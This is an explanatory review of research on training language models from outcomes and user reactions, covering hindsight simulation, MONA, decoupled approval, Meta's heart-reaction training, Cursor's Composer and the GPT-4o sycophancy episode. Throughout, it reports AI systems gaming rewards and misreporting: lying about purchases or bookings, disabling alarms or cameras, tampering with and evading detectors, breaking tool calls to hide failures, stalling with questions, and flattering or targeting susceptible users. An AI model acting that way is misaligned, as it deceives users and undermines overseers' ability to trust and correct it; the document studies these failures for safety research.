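| Llama-3-8B | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Immediate ratings | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Hindsight ratings | 58% | 62% | 60% |

Hindsight training improved on the original model by only 1 to 4 percentage points. In question answering and summaries, it outperformed training on immediate ratings mostly because immediate ratings made the model worse. The pattern was the same on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where training on immediate ratings made the model less accurate.

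### Options the customer didn't choose

Full hindsight raised utility by only about 0.05 more than partial hindsight, but an assistant trained on partial hindsight can steer a customer to the worse option. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and could not see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant said that only A was suitable, so the customer bought it.

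The purchase met the requirement, so a rater who learned only about A would be satisfied. But the customer had paid $180 too much, for a utility of 0.81, and the rater would have to know about B to detect the loss.

An assistant can also wrongly say that nothing is suitable. The customer then buys nothing, and partial hindsight may have no outcome to reveal. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. A lender who wrongly rejects an applicant has the same problem, because the mistake prevents the outcome that would expose it. Full hindsight solves the problem in the simulated shop, where the features of every item are recorded. A real shop could show raters the specifications of products that customers didn't buy, but not how those products would have performed in their homes.

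### Harms that appear later

Every simulation ends at some point, and raters can't penalize harm that comes later. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the first N steps are accurate, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference.

The limit shrinks quickly only if later rewards count for little. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a 30-day simulation could miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference, and a 365-day simulation up to 2.5%. But a simulator is likely to be less accurate about later days, so a longer simulation may replace missing outcomes with wrong ones.

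Some effects of AI advice take weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit faded over a month of use and did not lead to better psychological or social health. A simulation of a single conversation would show raters only the better mood.

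Harm can also occur outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI adviser, or to none. Those with an adviser discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The reported effect is on users' dealings with other people, so a simulator would have to track their friendships as well as their chats to detect it.

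*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models use only immediate preferences, and calls for preference data that cover longer periods. RLHS is an exception, but its simulated customers only had to find out whether a purchase was suitable. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on optimizing language models for well-being, developers use single-session ratings because they are cheap, and rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

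A longer simulation also has to predict the right outcome. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) simulates how users will respond to recommendations over ten turns. Its simulator adjusts sensibly to a user's history, predicting much less interest in a category after the researchers change five-star ratings to one-star ratings. But it predicts engagement, so a policy trained on it would learn to hold people's attention whether or not they benefit.

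### How far the assistant can reach

In RLHS, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, but the model simulating the customer still reads those claims before deciding what to buy and which service was better. An assistant could therefore learn to exploit that model's habits. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user that gave very predictable replies earned more reward than one trained with a more varied user, but became worse at the actual tasks.

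Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority every time, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but weak evidence, since a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten in about one test in 20. The scenarios also came from the training set, so the check doesn't show how the simulated customer would respond to an assistant that had learned to exploit it.

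Simulated users are less convincing in longer tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7 on a 100-point index of how closely their behavior and feedback resembled those of real users.

The shopping task also required little prediction from the simulator. The first version of *RLHS* describes the outcomes as ground truth supplied by the system, and the later version gives the same utility figures for partial hindsight. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up, whereas career or medical advice would require predicting outcomes. In one test, the assistant's own model, about a tenth of the size, replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator. Utility after PPO training was 0.12 instead of 0.18, so the method still worked with a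 weaker simulator, at least on this simple task.

Errors in the simulator can matter even if the assistant can't influence them. Suppose one laptop is worth 0.8 to a customer and another is worth 0.6, but the simulator scores the second at 0.9. Training on simulated outcomes would teach the assistant to recommend the second laptop, which is worth 0.2 less to the customer. The assistant can learn which products the simulator overrates and steer customers toward them. This is the winner's curse again, and more optimization would make it worse.

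With PPO, the reward model is trained on labels from raters who saw the outcomes, but it scores new answers using only the prompt and the answer. The policy can therefore overoptimize against it, as it can against any other frozen reward model.

Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they arrive slowly, and live users often rate a chatbot before they know how its advice turned out. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. In such processes, judging actions by their results could reward a multi-step plan to game the recorded outcome.

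## Approval computed from what happened next

Raters who see results can catch a false claim, but they can also end up rewarding the first step of a longer scheme. For example, a coding agent might remove an alarm in one change so that faults in its later changes go unrecorded. An evaluator that relied on the incident log would then score the removal highly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this, in which an overseer (a person or a model) scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be, without checking what happens afterwards.

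MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only together. It does not address single-step reward hacking, such as a flattering answer that wins a high rating on its own.

### Training on one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, so a high reward at the end strengthens the early steps that made it possible. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximize only

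r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is the approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later. Later results don't change either number.

Suppose fixing a fault earns 1 point immediately, while removing an alarm earns nothing at first but lets later changes earn 5 extra points. Ordinary training without discounting favors removing the alarm. If the overseer sees no later benefit in either step, the fix totals 1 point under MONA and the removal totals 0, so the agent learns to fix the fault. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that removing the alarm is part of a scheme. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones made of steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

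Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what, to prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change a reward by changing that thing. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. It therefore still gains by persuading the overseer that a useless step is promising, but it no longer gains from arranging a high reward later.

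### Approval-directed agents and decoupled approval

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which learn from an overseer's rating of each action. Such an agent could still tamper with the rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the incentive to do so.

Suppose an agent can either work, which its overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. The button adds 10 points to the agent's next rating. If the agent always gets a rating for the action it took, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so it learns to press.

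Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other:

| Action carried out | Rating if asked about working | Rating if asked about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |

Working now scores one point more than pressing in either case, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average training update if it adds the same amount to every action's rating.

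One test of decoupled approval used a three-dimensional game in which an agent collected apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The agent tampered in 78% of episodes under ordinary reinforcement learning, 18% when it learned from ratings of its own actions, and 6% with decoupled approval. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the 6% under decoupled approval may reflect accidents. A second version, which used Q-learning, reduced tampering less, from 26% to 12%.

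Uesato and colleagues also trained a detector on recorded examples of tampering and penalized the agent whenever the detector fired. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%. As with frozen reward models, the detector's success on another agent's behavior poorly predicted how it would perform against an agent optimized against it.

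Decoupled approval loses its guarantee when taking an action raises the rating of that action specifically, as a message that praises its own author might. It also requires accurate ratings. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human overseer would have to predict the effects of actions the agent never took.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

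In the first MONA experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of Gemini's own tests the code passed. Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards. The only difference was that, under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how Gemini learned to write tests.

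On a list-sorting problem, the ordinary agent eventually submitted the same test ten times. The test used an already sorted list, so code that returned the list unchanged passed every time. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse results on hidden tests.

In this environment, the agent could also hack the reward in a single step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw the agent do this in some cases. MONA did not discourage it, but a penalty for long programs removed the incentive.

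Another experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step.

Suppose the honest route takes 8 steps and earns 0.92, while the scheme takes 20 steps and earns 1.80. Ordinary training then favors the scheme. In this experiment, approval was the reward a well-behaved agent could still expect to earn from the new position. A step toward the hole leaves 7 more steps, so its approval is 0.93. A step away from the hole, to start blocking the camera, leaves 9 more, so its approval is 0.91. The MONA agent therefore prefers the honest step, but only by 0.02.

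Random errors in approval can easily outweigh such a small margin. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise, the agent had to look several steps ahead to perform the task well. Looking further ahead also made the scheme more likely, but even with a lot of noise, they found a range of distances at which the agent performed the task well without hacking.

Another set of runs started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this behavior with the intended one. Failure to discover the scheme therefore does not fully explain why the agent avoided it.

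### When a frozen model supplies the approval

The most important test for outcome-trained evaluators used loan applications. The agent summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. In the synthetic data, cash flow predicted the recorded answer 70% of the time, and nationality always did.

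A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent given ordinary training scored higher than this, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, which confirmed that nationality influenced its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference.

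Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they computed approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and they used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later decision did not affect the reward for its summary. But the agent's decisions again depended on nationality.

Using a frozen model prevents the agent from cooperating with its later self, but the agent can still learn what makes the frozen model score well. In this task, the frozen model scored better when a summary let nationality influence its decision. Approval depended only on the score, so it rewarded those summaries whether or not an overseer would have considered them fair.

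Developers who label steps by running a policy to the end are essentially computing approval from what happened next. Critics trained on these labels can therefore reward the first half of a scheme, even though they score each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels as a source of approval.

Retraining an evaluator on past outcomes can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a code judge starts out neutral about removing alarms. After a removal, the log shows few faults, so the retrained judge rates similar removals as safer. An assistant trained one step at a time would then learn to remove alarms, because the judge's approval of that step now reflects what followed earlier removals.

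Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, insist that approval must not depend on real consequences. In the comments, a reader proposed letting a weaker, trusted model learn from results while it evaluated a stronger model's suggestions. Another participant replied that the weaker model would learn to accept every suggestion and so stop constraining the stronger one. A later reply described a little outcome training as a fallback in case MONA didn't work well enough without it.

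### Six ways to compute approval

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to compute it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help. The agent can learn only steps that the overseer would know how to use.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. This also permits plans that the overseer can recognize as good but could not have devised or carried out. The main experiments used approval of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
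3. The overseer delegates the forecast to a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. This permits plans that only the predictor understands. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary would lead to a high score and bid up its forecast, without mentioning that the reason was nationality.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real environment, and uses the resulting reward. This blocks schemes that the overseer would be very unlikely to complete. It permits schemes in which the agent steers the overseer into completing them unknowingly, and the frozen model in the loan task was steered in this way.
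5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and approval depends on the simulated result. This permits nearly everything that ordinary training does, except schemes that rely on features of the real world missing from the simulator.
6. The overseer lets the agent finish in the real environment and works backward from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it permits the same schemes.

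The order is a prediction that the experiments tested only in part, and it applies only to multi-step schemes. An overseer who only forecasts results may be easier to fool about a single step than one who sees a simulation.

### A learned evaluator after 1,536 steps

An overseer can't personally score millions of steps, so developers would probably train a model to supply the approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this on the grid with the camera. Heath trained two simple classifiers on steps sampled from earlier runs. One estimated the chance of the intended behavior, the other the chance of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. For example, a step with estimates of 60% and 10% would get an approval of 0.5.

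This evaluator learns from past outcomes but doesn't see the result of the step it is scoring. It also needs training data that mark which past runs involved hacking. Those runs are easy to identify on a small grid, but MONA is meant for situations where overseers can't recognize hacking.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
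| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA, best learned evaluator | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the published result without independently repeating the training runs. Heath trained the agents with learned evaluators for 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly with one run per setting.

The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent had barely learned the task. An agent that never delivers a box loses 0.01 points on each of 50 steps and scores −0.5. The agent with the best learned evaluator averaged −0.363, which suggests it usually ran out of time. Blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes takes more skill than delivering one, so an agent this weak would seldom hack under any evaluator. Ordinary training might also have produced little hacking by step 1,536, so the 91.5% figure is a poor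 comparison.

The evaluator may also have been too inaccurate to teach the agent anything, good or bad. Heath points out that longer training could produce either competent behavior or renewed hacking. In the earlier experiments with frozen evaluators, results often improved before they declined, so a run that ends during the improvement can't show whether a decline would follow. A better test would compare the learned evaluator with ordinary training over many runs, at matching lengths of up to about a million steps.

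### Foresight or hindsight

MONA and hindsight simulation treat outcomes in opposite ways because they address different failures. An overseer who believed the false claim about the television's resolution would expect the customer to be happy and approve the claim, so MONA would reward the lie. Under hindsight simulation, a rater who saw the outcome would mark it down.

The advantage is reversed in the alarm case. An overseer who forecasts the result sees no benefit in removing the alarm, while a rater who sees the later record finds few faults and rates the removal higher.

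Farquhar and colleagues discuss hindsight simulation and present the frozen-model result as an example of hindsight feedback failing. They describe flattery as a single-step problem. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight and to deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as scalable oversight, which helps overseers evaluate actions they could not judge well alone.

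Neither set of experiments settles the disagreement. The simulated shoppers made one purchase from a fixed list of products, which left the assistant little opportunity for a multi-step scheme. None of the MONA experiments tested flattery. For complex processes with many stages, *RLHS* proposes adaptive simulations, in which the outcome depends on the context and the user's interactions. These could reveal more of the harm from bad advice, but if they included the agent's later actions, they could also reward it for a multi-step scheme.

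A possible compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of each action. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, a participant recommended this for agents that operate computers. If an agent trying to book a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer would see the wrong page open and could mark the click down before the agent had time to make it look better. This wouldn't help with advice whose effects take weeks to appear.

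### What foresight costs

An overseer who relies on forecasts can reward a good step only if they see why it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but proved to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would only hurt performance, because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward is imperfect, a step that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a way of exploiting the reward.

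How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to earn. If approval instead equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn, the agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert finished the task.

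In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that myopic training adds too little safety to justify how much harder it makes supervision. The supervisor has to predict how each action will turn out, whereas in ordinary training it only has to recognize a good result. Judging each of AlphaGo's moves in advance would have required a supervisor better at Go than any human. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how the audience reacts than from a draft.

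Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't prevent agents from planning ahead. For any approval function M, the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

makes the same actions best under ordinary training. For example, suppose a step has an approval of 0.9, the best next step has an approval of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward for the first step is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Its total value under ordinary training is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as its approval. An agent trained on approval may therefore learn to work out long-term consequences, just as an ordinary agent does.

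This equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process, as Ngo acknowledged. It also doesn't show that training on results is equally safe, because the equivalent reward uses the overseer's forecasts rather than the recorded results. Farquhar and colleagues accept the point about planning. They say MONA removes a training incentive but guarantees nothing, since an agent might still commit its later selves to a goal it acquired in some other way. A harmful plan might also happen to look best to the overseer at every step.

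Ngo's objection about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. A supervisor who imagines it in enough detail may be swayed by the propaganda and approve the opening, but one who imagines it only vaguely may be unable to tell a good opening from a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar danger, that a prediction market's forecasts could reflect the payoff from a scheme and so raise the approval for its first step.

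The dispute therefore depends on whether forecasts can be good enough to teach useful plans without also rewarding harmful ones. The test-writing experiment shows that they can be in a simple case. The overseer checked whether each test was correct, and this was enough to improve the programs even though it ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. But that task had only two steps, and building a rocket or running a company would require far more detailed forecasts.

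Farquhar and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and usually do less damage when the evaluation is wrong. This holds only if developers keep each step small enough, which may be difficult with very capable agents. In 2025 they advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, because overseers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

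## Chat and coding products trained on user reactions

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants already train them on what users do after each answer. Developers don't have to simulate these reactions, and they get far more of them than paid raters could provide. But reactions are harder to interpret. The training data may record only that a user tapped a heart under a message, when the user could have been thanking the chatbot, agreeing with it or ending the conversation.

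### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to react with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the assistant on these reactions. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users stayed. When a new user's first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

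The evaluator was a reward model with 8 billion parameters that read up to ten turns of a conversation and estimated the chance that the latest response would get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million examples from live traffic. Only about 1,000 of them would have had hearts at the natural rate, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. On later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

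Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. Separate reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Finally, they ran an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
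|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

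Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. People prefer an answer that scores 0.25 higher 56% of the time, so even the aggressive version's loss was modest.

The aggressive version also learned to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. This is causal Goodhart, because a warm farewell was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but adding one doesn't improve the conversation.

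The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version added "bye" to about 2% more of its messages. If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

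### What the 0.95 correlation covers

Han and colleagues also checked whether the reward model could predict live reactions to a new assistant. They took ten earlier models that Meta had already tested on users, used the reward model to score their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each model's average score with the change in its rate of heart reactions from live users. The correlation was 0.95. They therefore propose requiring new models to pass a test based on this score before deployment, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, safety and instruction following.

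None of those ten models had been optimized for hearts. The correlation shows that the reward model can compare assistants that differ for other reasons, but a frozen reward model can do this well and still fail on a policy trained against it. The two optimized versions provide a small test of whether that happened here. The reward model predicted gains of 18% and 33% over the baseline, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the margins of error of the live results.

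The reward model therefore still predicted hearts fairly well under optimization, but hearts became a worse guide to quality, which was the larger problem. A gate based on predicted hearts alone would have ranked the aggressive version first. Retraining on new reactions could correct the needless goodbyes if users stopped rewarding them, but not a cheerful falsehood that users liked.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by trying several weights, and judged that the moderate version struck a good balance. For future work, they suggest rewarding heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that saying goodbye before a task is finished would not be rewarded.

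### A coding model updated every five hours

Meta's experiment used one batch of reactions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, repeats the whole loop as often as every five hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains Composer, its coding model:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
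2. It updates the model on those rewards.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version.

Because of this speed, nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is updating. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

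In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are.

Cursor also describes two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken tool call counts as 0 because the example is discarded. Training discouraged failed attempts but not broken calls, so Composer learned to break its tool calls on tasks it would probably fail. A lender's rejections also leave outcomes unrecorded,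 but here the policy being trained controlled which of its own failures were recorded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which in this example makes them worth −1, less than a real attempt.

In the second exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and its editing rate fell. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. Asking then scores better on average than editing whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than keep it. Asking is reasonable when a request is vague, but the reward didn't penalize questions about clear requests either.

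Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would be one way to do this. If each question lost the model 0.4 points in the example, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing only when the edit had less than a 30% chance of acceptance.

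The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model, while training in simulated coding sessions, began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The team watches for such behaviors and occasionally adds rewards to discourage them.

Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, and Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026. Data from its users now also help train a more general model, Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, that model's training data included trillions of tokens that capture developers' work with coding agents.

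### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor agreeable responses. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

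A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Developers who had tested only the lower weight would not see the reversal.

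The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and people in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test of several candidate versions, the winner was the one whose responses users preferred and that brought them back most often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking, but the company gave more weight to the performance figures.

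Users complained about the flattery immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the late-March version OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

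In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account, a few days later, promised several changes to how OpenAI approves a release:

- Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block a launch even if the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
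- Hands-on testing has more influence on the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

Long-term satisfaction may not be a much better target, because people who depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI finally removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (Engadget, *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*). Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired the model because the company had failed to contain its potential harms.

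GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, was less validating. Outside experts found it safer, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, a kind of pressure that better launch tests don't remove.

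### Learning which users to flatter

A simulation had produced similar behavior before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on simulated users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its responses, then repeated the process with the updated model.

In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

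In another scenario, users discussed problems such as drug use as they might with a therapist. Most gave sensible ratings, but a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving other users appropriate advice.

Average ratings would not reveal such targeting. Suppose encouraging susceptible users raises their approval rate for the model from 40% to 90%, while the rate among everyone else stays at 60%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate rises from 59.6% to 60.6%, which would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test.

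Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but these barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. They did improve the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead.

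The users were simulated, and their background information described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged without such explicit labels, but real users may provide weaker clues. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more clues, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

### Which exploits live users expose

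Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to hack its reward, but argue that the hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report." They acknowledge that this argument assumes the reward captures what users want.

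Training on user reactions works best for faults that users notice right away. A programmer can see that the work isn't getting done when a coding assistant keeps asking questions instead of editing, but the reward formula kept favoring questions until engineers saw the editing rate fall and changed it. Live use exposed the fault, but retraining on users' reactions would not have fixed it.

The GPT-4o complaints also partly support the argument, since OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days. But people in the A/B test had, on average, liked that version, contrary to the complaints. OpenAI went back to the milder March version, which had been in use for about a month.

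People often don't recognize flattery as a fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a more challenging chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would have rewarded the sycophancy that caused the harm.

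Users also can't report damage that hasn't appeared yet. A traveler may give a false booking confirmation a thumbs-up and learn that it was false only at the airport. Hindsight ratings would catch this, but Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to capture damage that appears later.

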